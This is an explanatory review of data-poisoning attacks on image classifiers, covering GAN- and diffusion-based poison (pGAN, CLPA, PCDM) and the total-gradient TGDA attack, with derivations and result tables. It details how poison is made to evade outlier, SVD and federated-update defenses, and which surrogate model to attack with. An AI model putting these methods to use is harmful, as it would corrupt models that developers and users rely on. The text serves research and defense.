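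The filter did not stop the attack. For every α of 0.1 or more, it rejected a smaller fraction of the poison than of the genuine images, so filtering slightly increased the poison's share of the data. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator produces typical digits and ignores rare variants, while real handwriting includes odd examples that the detector discards. Even at α = 0 the filter caught little, perhaps because threes and fives look alike. Many of the generated digits combine the two, such as a 5 with the top stroke of a 3. The fake ankle boots look like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, and some genuine images in the dataset are just as ambiguous.

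With α = 0.1, the strongest setting tested, the error on MNIST rose from 2.5% without poison to more than 12% with 40% poison. Higher values of α did less damage. Fashion-MNIST was harder to poison, even though its clean error was higher, at 4.75%.

Muñoz-González and colleagues compared pGAN with label flipping. Because arbitrary wrong labels are easy to detect, they flipped only the labels of images that were already close to the average of the other class. pGAN raised the error more than this did. Label flipping caused mistakes in both directions, while pGAN only made the victim misclassify more threes as fives. The researchers concede that unrestricted label flipping might well beat pGAN if the victim used no filter.

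### Larger training sets and ten classes

The attack did less damage when there was more training data. When Muñoz-González and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images and kept 20% of it poisoned, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier narrowed. They conclude that large training sets limit indiscriminate attacks but may still leave a model open to attacks on particular inputs or classes.

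Their last experiment supports this. They trained pGAN on threes and fives only, then used its output to poison the 10,000-image training set of a classifier for all ten digits. With 4% of the training set poisoned, the classifier mistook 13.1% of threes for fives, up from 1.1%, while its overall error rose only slightly. Threes make up about a tenth of the test images, so 12 extra percentage points of error on that digit add about 1.2 points overall.

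The 4% of poison was also concentrated in one class. All 400 images were labeled 5, and a random sample of 10,000 MNIST digits contains only about 900 genuine fives. An attacker would need several times as much poison, spread across every class, to do the same damage to all ten digits, so pGAN achieved little as an availability attack at this share.

### Three percent of the full MNIST training set

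Lu and colleagues later measured pGAN under stricter conditions. They kept all 42,000 clean training images, added 3% poison, and retrained each victim from scratch on all ten digits. The last two columns convert the accuracies into error rates:

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop | Clean error | Poisoned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.52 points | 7.65% | 10.17% |
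| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 1.09 points | 1.96% | 3.05% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.74 points | 0.87% | 1.61% |

These drops are far smaller than the ten points that pGAN achieved on threes and fives with a 40% share. The convolutional network, which was initially the most accurate, lost the least, but its error almost doubled. Its drop of 0.74 points is about eight times what the back-gradient attack achieved against a convolutional network with the same budget. The back-gradient attack uses a better gradient, but this evidently matters less than being able to produce and train with poison in bulk. A filter that discards the training points with the highest loss barely changed pGAN's results.

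### Generated poison with correct labels

Many of pGAN's images look mislabeled to a human checker, even if they pass an automatic filter. Zhao and Lao (2022), in *CLPA*, try to generate poison whose labels look right. Every classifier misclassifies some ordinary images, which they treat as "natural poisoned data". Their generator learns to produce new images that resemble these.

The training has two phases. The first produces a GAN that generates realistic images. For the ImageNet experiments, Zhao and Lao used an existing GAN, BigGAN, because training such a large model from scratch takes a long time. In the second phase, they fine-tune the generator with a triplet loss, which compares three examples and is low when the first is closer to the second than to the third. They use it to move the generated images toward the region where naturally misclassified images lie.

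Zhao and Lao report that the attack works against several types of model on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also evades a defense based on singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and removes points that lie unusually far along them. They describe CLPA as the first clean-label availability attack, but DeepConfuse had already kept all labels unchanged in 2019. Unlike DeepConfuse, CLPA synthesizes new images, so the attacker does not have to alter the victim's own.

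It is less clear why such images should do harm than it is for pGAN. A difficult image with a correct label normally helps training, because it corrects a mistake. For CLPA to work, the generated images must mislead the classifier about the boundary between classes even though a person would agree with their labels.

### Diffusion models in federated learning

Newer attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and then generates new ones from pure noise, step by step. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to attack federated learning, in which many devices ("clients") train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own images, and a central server averages the copies. The attacker controls some of the clients and can change their data but not how they train.

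The attack changes a standard diffusion model in two ways. It adds a random "poisoning vector" to the image features at each step, and the attacker sets the vector's mean and spread to control how distorted the results are. It also uses fewer, coarser steps. A standard model takes about 1,000 steps, while Sun and colleagues estimate that about 48 are enough if each adds much more noise. The coarse steps save computing time and leave the images vague, as the attacker intends. Each malicious client then trains on these images, with unchanged labels, instead of on its genuine data.

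PCDM has no counterpart to pGAN's classifier. Its diffusion model is trained only to predict noise, so no gradient moves the images toward greater damage. The attacker can therefore increase the damage only by adjusting settings such as the spread of the poisoning vector.

Sun and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with 20 training in each of 200 rounds. The table gives the accuracy drops when the data were spread evenly across clients. VagueGAN is an earlier attack that generates vague images with a GAN. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

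| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Malicious clients | Label flipping | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 5% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | 98.7% | 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 30% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 5% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 30% | 9.0 | 16.3 | 18.4 |

If all clients hold equal amounts of data, 5% malicious clients correspond to a budget of 5.3%, and 30% to a budget of 43%. Sun and colleagues describe PCDM as consistently more effective than the other attacks, but VagueGAN did more damage on CIFAR-100 with 5% and 20% malicious clients. The two attacks differ by less than a point on CIFAR-10. Some of each drop may also come from losing the malicious clients' genuine images. This loss matters most on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class.

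The stronger argument for diffusion is that its poisoning is harder to detect. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of images. When Sun and colleagues plotted the model updates that clients sent to the server, those from VagueGAN clients fell among the benign ones but covered a much smaller area, so a defender can recognize them by their uniformity. The updates from PCDM clients were spread as widely as the benign ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that pGAN is prone to mode collapse too. The outlier filter in their experiments could not have revealed it, because it never compares the suspicious images with one another.

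## Poisoning as a leader-follower game solved with total gradients

pGAN produces poison in bulk, but the gradient that trains its generator leaves out how the poison shifts the victim's weights. The back-gradient attack includes that shift but builds its images one at a time. The total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) attack, which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, trains a generator with a gradient that includes the shift. It gets the missing part from a formula, so the attacker does not have to retrace a training run.

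### The attacker moves first

Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then picks the best response to it. A leader who can predict the follower's response to each action can choose the action whose response is most favorable to the leader.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) gives an example with two firms that sell the same good. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and a unit costs the first firm 5 to make and the second firm 2. If both choose their output at the same time, they settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can raise its profit by changing only its own output. There, the first firm makes about 31 units and earns 940. If it instead commits to 46 units before the second firm decides, the second firm's best response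 is to cut its output from about 34 units to 26, and the first firm earns 1,058.

In data poisoning, the attacker leads by planting poisoned images, and the victim follows by training on them. Let *x* stand for all the pixels of all the poisoned images together. The follower's loss *f* is the training loss on the mixed data, and the leader's loss ℓ is the loss on clean validation images:

$$f(x, w) = L(D_{train}\cup D_p,\, w), \qquad \ell(w) = L(D_{val},\, w)$$

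In this notation, the bilevel problem is to choose the poison *x* that maximizes $\ell(w_*(x))$, where $w_*(x)$ are the weights that minimize *f* given *x*. The game is non-zero-sum because the victim minimizes *f* while the attacker maximizes a different loss, ℓ. A change to the poison can move the two losses in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Lu and colleagues prefer to describe poisoning as a game because this draws attention to the order in which the players move. They also tested a version in which the victim moves first, as a victim who knows about poisoning might.

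### Deriving the total gradient

The simplest way to play such a game is gradient descent ascent, in which the players alternate. The victim changes *w* to lower *f*, and the attacker changes *x* to raise ℓ. The attacker's step fails here because the poison does not appear in ℓ, so the partial derivative $\nabla_x \ell$ is zero.

The attacker needs the total gradient $D_x\ell$, which includes the follower's response. When training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

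$$\nabla_w f(x, w_*(x)) = 0$$

This holds for every choice of poison, so if *x* changes a little, the weights must change by just enough to bring the gradient back to zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to *x* gives

$$\nabla^2_{wx} f + \nabla^2_{ww} f\cdot\frac{dw_*}{dx} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dw_*}{dx} = -\left(\nabla^2_{ww} f\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{wx} f$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{ww} f$ is the Hessian of the training loss. If it is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, the implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth response $w_*(x)$ exists near the current point and has this derivative. The chain rule then gives the attacker's gradient:

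$$D_x \ell = \nabla_x \ell + \left(\frac{dw_*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w \ell = -\,\nabla^2_{xw} f\cdot\left(\nabla^2_{ww} f\right)^{-1}\cdot\nabla_w \ell$$

The product, read from right to left, starts with the vector $\nabla_w\ell$, the direction in weight space in which the validation loss rises fastest. The inverse Hessian rescales this vector by how far the weights can move during training, which is a long way where the training loss is nearly flat and very little where it is steeply curved. The last matrix, with one row per pixel and one column per weight, turns the result into changes to the poisoned pixels. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient.

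The formula also has uses outside poisoning. *FOSSIL* (2025), for example, applies it to choosing how much weight to give each training example when data are scarce or unbalanced.

### A victim with one weight

Suppose the model is a single number *w*. The clean data pull it toward *c*, the poison pulls it toward *x* with a strength equal to the budget ε, and the validation loss is lowest at *v*:

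$$f(x,w) = \tfrac12 (w-c)^2 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(w-x)^2, \qquad \ell(w) = \tfrac12 (w-v)^2$$

Setting the derivative of *f* to zero gives $(w-c)+\varepsilon(w-x)=0$, and therefore

$$w_* = \frac{c+\varepsilon x}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{dw_*}{dx} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The general formula agrees. The Hessian is 1 + ε, the mixed derivative is −ε and the slope of the validation loss is $w_*-v$, so

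$$D_x\ell = -(-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot(w_*-v) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,(w_*-v)$$

With c = v = 0, x = 1 and a 3% budget, the trained weight is $w_* = 0.03/1.03 \approx 0.029$. The total gradient is about 0.029 × 0.029, or 0.00085. The partial derivative of ℓ with respect to *x* is zero, as before.

The gradient is this small because both of its factors are small. The first, ε/(1+ε), is the poison share λ, which limits how far the model moves for each unit the poison moves. The second is small because a model trained mostly on clean data is near the minimum of the validation loss, where the slope is almost zero. At *x* = 0 the poison matches the clean data and even the total gradient vanishes, although moving *x* in either direction would raise the validation loss. The attacker gains more as the poison moves away from the clean data, but pixels have a limited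 range. If *x* cannot exceed 1, the validation loss cannot exceed 0.00042.

### What the zero-sum version gets wrong

Some older attacks, which Lu and colleagues adapted for comparison, avoid the Hessian by giving both players the same loss:

$$\max_x\,\min_w\; f(x, w)$$

This zero-sum version is much easier to solve. *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the total and partial derivatives are equal when the follower is at its optimum, because the correction for the follower's response contains the factor $\nabla_w f$, which is zero there. The attacker can therefore treat the trained weights as fixed and change the pixels to raise the training loss. If the two losses differ, that factor becomes $\nabla_w\ell$, which is generally not zero, and Zhang and colleagues say that the leader then has to use the total derivative.

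The drawback is that *f* includes the loss on the poison itself, which can mislead an attacker, as the one-weight model shows. As before, c = 0, x = 1 and ε = 0.03, but the validation images now differ slightly from the training images, so v = 0.1. The trained weight is still 0.029, and the attacker should push it down, away from 0.1. The total gradient is −0.002, so the non-zero-sum attacker correctly lowers *x*. The zero-sum gradient is ε(x − w*) ≈ +0.029, because moving the poison further from the model raises the training loss. An attacker who follows it raises *x*, which pulls the weight toward 0.1 and improves the model on the validation images. Something similar may explain why the zero-sum attack made two of Lu and colleagues' neural networks slightly more accurate.

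An improved zero-sum attack uses only poison that has a low loss under a chosen set of bad weights. The attacker must first find those weights, usually by training a model on flipped labels, but flipped labels hardly damage a neural network.

### Computing the gradient without the Hessian

The Hessian *H* of even a small network is too large to handle directly, but the attacker needs only the product of its inverse with one vector, $g = \nabla_w\ell$. The attacker finds this product by solving *Hu = g* for the vector *u*.

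Conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method, solves such systems using only products of *H* with vectors. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in ordinary training, can supply each product directly:

$$Hv = \nabla_w\big(\nabla_w f^{\top} v\big)$$

The software computes the gradient of *f*, takes its dot product with the fixed vector *v*, and differentiates the resulting number. The time and memory this takes grow in proportion to the number of weights instead of its square.

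The whole calculation has three steps:

1. The attacker computes $g = \nabla_w\ell$ on the validation images.
2. The attacker runs conjugate gradient for a fixed number of iterations to find *u* with *Hu ≈ g*.
3. The attacker takes the dot product of $\nabla_w f$ with *u*, holds *u* fixed, and differentiates with respect to the poisoned pixels. The negative of the result is the total gradient.

In the one-weight example, *g* is 0.0291 and *H* is 1.03, so *u* is 0.0283. Step 3 multiplies this by −0.03 and flips the sign, which gives 0.00085 again.

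In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient can need as many iterations as there are weights, but users stop far earlier. Zhang and colleagues, whose implementation Lu and colleagues follow, used 16 iterations when they trained a GAN on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. An epoch (one pass through the data) took 6.1 seconds, versus 2.8 seconds for gradient descent ascent with 20 follower updates per leader update. These methods are still used. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same products and solver for a network design problem.

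### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires training to have reached a minimum at which the Hessian is invertible. Neither condition is safe for a deep network.

During the attack, the victim's network takes only a limited number of training steps between changes to the poison, so the training gradient is small at best, and the formula's assumption that it is zero may not hold. The network may also be at a point where the loss curves downward in some directions. Gradient descent moves away from such a point, so the formula can give a shift with the wrong sign. Conjugate gradient can also break down there, since it requires the loss to curve upward in every direction.

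The Hessian can fail to be invertible even at a true minimum. A classifier usually turns one score per class into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. This is harmless because the validation loss is flat in that direction too. A more serious problem arises when a network has more weights than it needs and can fit its training data equally well in many ways that differ on the validation images. The trained weights then depend on where training began as well as on the poison.

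A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant μ to the curvature in every direction, so the attacker solves $(H+\mu I)u = g$. With μ = 0.01, the component of $g$ along a direction with curvature 0.001 is multiplied by about 91 instead of 1,000. This keeps nearly flat directions from dominating the result, but the result is no longer the exact derivative.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing evidence that influence functions, which use the same inverse Hessian to estimate how a training point affects a model, are inaccurate for neural networks. TGDA therefore follows an approximate gradient on a deep network, and its use there has to be justified by how well the poison works.

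Even where the assumptions hold, TGDA can be slow. Zhang and colleagues found that near a solution of a zero-sum game, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by (κ−1)/(κ+1) at best, where κ is the ratio of the follower's largest curvature to its smallest. In one of their small GAN problems, κ was above 10,000. When κ is 10,000, halving the distance takes at least about 3,500 steps.

### The link to unrolled training

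The back-gradient attack also estimates how the weights respond to the poison, but it does so by differentiating through a fixed number *k* of training steps. The two approaches are closely related. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) reviews a result that holds when the model has already converged. Differentiating through *k* further steps of gradient descent then gives the same answer as replacing the inverse Hessian with the first *k* terms of a series:

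$$H^{-1} \approx \eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(I-\eta H)^j$$

As *k* grows, the sum approaches the true inverse if the steps are small enough for gradient descent to converge. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* derives the same limit, so Lu and colleagues describe TGDA as unrolling with infinitely many steps.

The table shows what a shorter unrolling leaves out. For a step size η of 0.1, it gives the factor by which each method scales a direction in weight space, depending on the curvature of the training loss in that direction.

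| Curvature | 1 step | 20 steps | 60 steps | Exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1,000 |

A single step, as in DeepConfuse, treats all directions alike. Sixty steps, as in the back-gradient attack on logistic regression, are enough for steep directions but capture less than 1% of the response in the flattest one. The exact inverse emphasizes the flat directions, along which full training could eventually move the weights far.

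Unrolling has the advantage that its result stays finite even if the Hessian has no inverse, because no factor can exceed *k*η, which is 6 after 60 steps. Real training also runs for a finite number of steps, and if it stops before the weights have moved far along the flat directions, the exact formula overstates their movement.

The two methods differ more clearly in memory. *Bilevel methods for image reconstruction* (2021) reports that differentiating backward through many steps can take a prohibitive amount of memory. TGDA's formula uses only the current weights, so it neither stores the training path nor retraces it as the back-gradient attack does. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) makes the same comparison for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. Unrolling needs more memory as the number of steps grows, while the memory needed for the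 paper's implicit method depends only on the number of weights and settings.

### The three stages of the attack

In TGDA, a generator with weights θ produces the poison, and the attacker updates θ instead of the pixels. For MNIST, the generator has three fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, it is an autoencoder with three convolutional layers that compress the image and three that expand it. The generator receives a training image joined to its label and outputs a new image of the same size, which keeps the original label. Lu and colleagues therefore call the attack clean-label. They include the label in the input because earlier attacks optimized the image without considering the label.

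In the first stage, pretraining, the attacker trains the generator to reproduce its input images, as an ordinary autoencoder does, and separately trains a copy of the victim's network on the clean data for 100 epochs. That network's test accuracy is the baseline. After pretraining, the generator's output resembles real images, but nothing in the attacker's loss enforces this resemblance in later training, and TGDA does not limit how much a pixel may change.

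The second stage is the game itself. The attacker takes the first εN training images as raw material for the poison, or 1,260 images for MNIST at a 3% budget, and repeats two steps for 200 epochs:

1. The attacker updates the generator *m* times by total gradient ascent:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, D_\theta\ell, \qquad D_\theta\ell = -\,\nabla^2_{\theta w} f\cdot\left(\nabla^2_{ww} f\right)^{-1}\cdot\nabla_w\ell$$
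2. The attacker trains the simulated victim for *n* steps on clean data plus the generator's current output:
$$w \leftarrow w - \beta\,\nabla_w f$$

The victim's copy continues from its latest weights in each round. By default *m* is 1, *n* is 20, α is 0.01 and β is 0.1, so the victim adapts much faster than the poison changes. The total gradient assumes that the follower has already responded, so Fiez and colleagues require the leader to learn more slowly. Lu and colleagues also argue that a larger *n* is more realistic than the value of 1 that earlier attacks usually used, because developers train a deployed model until it converges.

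Unlike pGAN's classifier, the simulated victim trains on the amount of poison that the attacker will actually inject.

The third stage is the test. The generator turns all 1,260 inputs into poisoned images in one pass. A new network then trains from scratch on the mixed data. Its settings have to match the baseline network's, because a network that trained for fewer steps could score lower just from having learned less.

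The formula predicts how the poison shifts the minimum that the simulated victim currently occupies, but the new network starts from different random weights and may reach another minimum. The attack works only if the same images also harm a network at that other minimum, which the total gradient does not measure. The theory of these games also does not guarantee that the attacker finds the worst possible poison. Fiez and colleagues prove that their stochastic version of the method converges to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games, under conditions that include a suitable starting point. For non-zero-sum games, such as poisoning, they prove only that it converges to stable points, which may not be equilibria.

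Lu and colleagues considered two other algorithms that use the inverse Hessian. One of them, gradient descent Newton, replaces the victim's ordinary training steps with Newton steps, which use the Hessian to jump toward the minimum. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent Newton converges faster than TGDA near a solution, and that TGDA is a simplified approximation of it. But in preliminary poisoning experiments, TGDA was the most effective of the three.

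### Why a larger budget takes no longer

An attack that optimizes images one at a time needs ten times the work to produce ten times as many poisoned images. TGDA solves one linear system per generator update, regardless of the number of poisoned images. The size of that system is the number of weights in the victim's network, and its right-hand side is a single vector computed from the validation images. The poisoned images enter through the training loss, which the attacker evaluates on batches of a fixed size (1,000 images for MNIST). The number of weights in the generator also stays the same however many images are poisoned.

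Only the last steps take longer as ε grows. Producing the images takes a single pass, and the final training run uses a larger dataset.

The running time depends on the victim's network instead, because every conjugate gradient iteration differentiates through the whole network. Generator updates take much more computation than victim steps, so 20 generator updates with one victim step take ten times as much computation as one generator update with 20 victim steps. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still requires a lot of computation for deep networks such as ResNet and for datasets as large as ImageNet.

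## What the total-gradient attack achieved on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues tested TGDA on five victim models with a 3% budget, which meant adding 1,260 poisoned images to 42,000 clean ones for MNIST and 1,050 to 35,000 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST victims were logistic regression, a three-layer fully connected network and a small convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 victims were another small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. All five were trained on all ten classes, whereas some earlier studies had made the task easier by using only two.

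### Accuracy drops and running times

They compared TGDA with five other attacks at the same budget:

- Label flipping adds training images with wrong labels. Lu and colleagues replaced each label *y* with 10 − *y*, so an 8 becomes a 2. Taken literally, the rule leaves a 5 unchanged and turns a 0 into a nonexistent 10, so they presumably treated those digits differently.
- Min-max is the zero-sum attack, designed for convex models.
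- Improved min-max is the zero-sum version that relies on a set of bad weights found beforehand.
- The back-gradient attack differentiates through a shortened training run.
- MetaPoison differentiates through only two training steps but averages the result over 24 networks. Its designers meant it for targeted attacks, and Lu and colleagues adapted it.

The table gives each accuracy drop in percentage points, with the hours of computation in brackets. A negative drop is a gain in accuracy, and a dash marks a combination that Lu and colleagues did not run. Label flipping needs no computation.

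| Victim | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Min-max | Improved min-max | Back-gradient | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.55 (0.7) | 2.79 (19) | 2.53 (27) | – | 2.79 (1.1) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.04% | 0.05 | −0.03 (13) | 0.22 (73) | 0.37 (239) | – | 1.50 (15) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.13% | 0.01 | −0.42 (63) | 0.06 (246) | 0.09 (2,153) | – | 1.11 (75) |
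| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 69.44% | 0.45 | – | – | – | 1.13 (35) | 4.29 (42) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | – | – | 2.05 (108) | 5.54 (162) |

Three of these drops differ slightly from what the published accuracies imply. For example, MetaPoison's drop on the small CIFAR-10 network should be 1.30, and the back-gradient attack's drop on the MNIST convolutional network should be 0.11. The differences do not affect the ranking.

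On logistic regression, improved min-max did exactly as much damage as TGDA, and plain min-max came within a quarter of a point in less time. On neural networks, both min-max attacks did very little damage, while TGDA did four times as much as the back-gradient attack to the fully connected network and twelve times as much to the convolutional one. Across the three MNIST victims, pGAN came closer to TGDA than any attack in the table, with accuracy drops only 0.27 to 0.41 points smaller.

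Improved min-max usually takes its bad weights from a model trained on flipped labels, but even a large number of flipped labels does not produce a bad network. When Lu and colleagues flipped labels at a 100% budget, the fully connected network lost 0.1 points and the convolutional network lost 0.07. This is surprising if they used the same rule as before, because half of the eights would then be labeled 2. It makes more sense if the wrong labels were spread over many classes, so that each digit's most common label was still the right one.

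Lu and colleagues describe TGDA as at least an order of magnitude faster than earlier attacks, but only the back-gradient attack was that much slower on every victim. It took 90 days on the MNIST convolutional network, about 1.7 hours per poisoned image, while TGDA made the whole set in three days. Plain min-max was slightly faster than TGDA on all three MNIST victims, and MetaPoison was faster on both CIFAR-10 networks.

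For large networks such as ResNet-18, TGDA required too much computation to run as designed. Lu and colleagues split the dataset into eight parts and ran a separate attack on each, using eight GPUs. If they divided the 35,000 clean images evenly, each simulated victim trained on about 4,400 images, while the real victim trained on all 35,000 plus the combined poison. If the 162 hours are elapsed time, the attack used nearly 1,300 GPU-hours, or 54 days on a single GPU.

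### The drops compared with the budget

A drop of 1.11 points on the 10,000 MNIST test images means 111 extra mistakes, in addition to the 87 that the clean convolutional network made. The choice between points and relative error changes which victim looks most vulnerable:

| Victim | Drop in points | Clean error | Poisoned error | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 7.65% | 10.44% | 36% |
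| MNIST, fully connected | 1.50 | 1.96% | 3.46% | 77% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.11 | 0.87% | 1.98% | 128% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4.29 | 30.56% | 34.85% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 5.05% | 10.59% | 110% |

Lu and colleagues conclude from the accuracy drops on MNIST that neural networks resist poisoning better than logistic regression, and that the convolutional network resists it best. The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 had both a larger drop in accuracy and a larger relative increase in errors than the much simpler convolutional network. Lu and colleagues also suggest that MNIST is harder to poison than CIFAR-10. The drops in percentage points fit this, but the relative increase in errors was largest on MNIST.

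With a poisoning budget of 3%, logistic regression on MNIST lost nearly 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the two MNIST networks lost a half and about a third as many points as the budget. The CIFAR-10 networks lost 1.4 and 1.8 times as many points as the budget. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, described the loss in neural networks as consistently smaller than the budget, which is true of MNIST but not of CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, Lu and colleagues reported in 2023 that 3% TGDA poison lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, by 4.42 points from a clean accuracy of 66.65%.

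Even the accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 were smaller than Lu and colleagues had hoped. They wanted a poisoning budget of ε to cause a drop far larger than ε, as seems possible in simpler settings, but adding more poison increased the damage only modestly.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments, changing one part of TGDA at a time. For the convolutional network, they did not vary the number of generator updates per round (*m*) or the number of training steps for the simulated victim (*n*).

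| Version of the attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (*m* = 1, *n* = 20) | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Victim moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Zero-sum game | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Generator without pretraining | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Cold start | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| *m* = 1, *n* = 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
| *m* = 1, *n* = 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 | – |
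| *m* = 20, *n* = 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 | – |
| *m* = 20, *n* = 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 | – |

The order of play mattered most for the convolutional network, whose accuracy drop was less than half as large when the victim led. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if its developer acts one step ahead of the attacker. But their protocol ends with ordinary retraining on the poison, so the comparison probably measures which game produces more effective poison. It does not test a defense that a developer could use.

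The attack failed when both players had the same loss. The poison even lowered the convolutional network's error from 0.87% to 0.45%. A shared loss can still do harm on some models, since plain min-max raised logistic regression's error by 2.55 points. For the two neural networks, the results match those of min-max to the hundredth of a point, so both sets of figures may come from the same runs.

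Pretraining was essential. Without it, the generator starts from random weights and its images look nothing like digits. Lu and colleagues take the weak results as proof that poison must resemble clean data to do harm. Their own pictures cast doubt on this for logistic regression, where the standard attack's poison is visibly different from clean digits but did ten times as much damage as the poison from the generator without pretraining. A simpler explanation is that 200 epochs are too few for a generator that starts from random weights. For the networks, either explanation could be right.

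The results for *m* and *n* are harder to interpret. With *n* = 0, the simulated victim keeps its clean weights, and the attack fails. The total gradient predicts how the weights respond to a small change in the poison, but evidently the attacker can't rely on that prediction for long without retraining the victim. A single training step per round restored most of the attack's effect.

The formula assumes that the victim has fully adapted to the current poison, so more victim steps should help. They did with one generator update, but the strongest attack used 20 generator updates and one victim step, and took ten times as much computation as the standard version. Lu and colleagues explain that more generator updates solve the attacker's problem better. This can't fully explain the result, because with 20 victim steps, 20 generator updates did worse than one.

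The cold-start version resets the simulated victim to its clean, pretrained weights in every round instead of continuing from the latest weights, and its poison was somewhat weaker on all three models. Neither version imitates the final test, in which a network starts from random weights. Training a new network for every round, as DeepConfuse does, would imitate the test more closely but take much more computation.

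### Poison made for a different model

In all of these experiments the attacker knows which kind of model the victim will train. Lu and colleagues also made poison on one MNIST model and used it against the others:

| Poison made on | Drop for logistic regression | Drop for fully connected | Drop for convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
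| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made on logistic regression barely affected the neural networks, but poison made on the convolutional network worked on all three models and hurt the fully connected network almost as much as poison made on that network did. An attacker who does not know the victim's model should therefore use the convolutional network as the surrogate, although computing the poison takes 75 hours, compared with 1.1 and 15 hours for the other two models.

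The strangest result in the table is that poison made on the convolutional network hurt logistic regression more (3.22 points) than poison made specifically for it (2.79 points). If TGDA had found the worst possible poison for logistic regression, no other set of 1,260 images could have done more damage. The difference of 0.43 points is about six times the standard deviation of the 2.79 result across its three runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even the version with 20 generator updates, which takes more computation, reached only 3.06 points.

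The mathematics is most reliable when the victim is logistic regression, because its loss is convex and the doubts about flat directions and multiple minima in deep networks mostly do not apply. Even there, TGDA missed better poison that a generator of the same design could produce, so the search itself must have stopped short. There is little reason to think that it did better on the neural networks.

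Lu and colleagues did not test transfer on CIFAR-10. It would be useful to know whether poison made on the small network also harms ResNet-18, since that poison takes about a quarter of the time to compute.

### Evidence that stronger poison exists

In 2022 Lu and colleagues mentioned another attack, gradient matching, but left it for future work. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data and defines a reversed loss, which is low when the network misclassifies clean images, so a training step on it would make the network worse. The attacker then changes the poisoned images until their ordinary training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the reversed loss. This doesn't require an inverse Hessian or retraining the simulated victim.

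Lu and colleagues ran this attack in 2023 with a 3% budget, and it did more damage than TGDA to every victim:

| Victim | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

The margin is small on ResNet-18, but the two MNIST networks lost nearly twice as much. TGDA's main claimed advantage is that its gradient includes the victim's response, yet an attack that never computes that response beat it. The comparison with the zero-sum game shows that the attacker needs the right objective, but not that pursuing it requires the total gradient.

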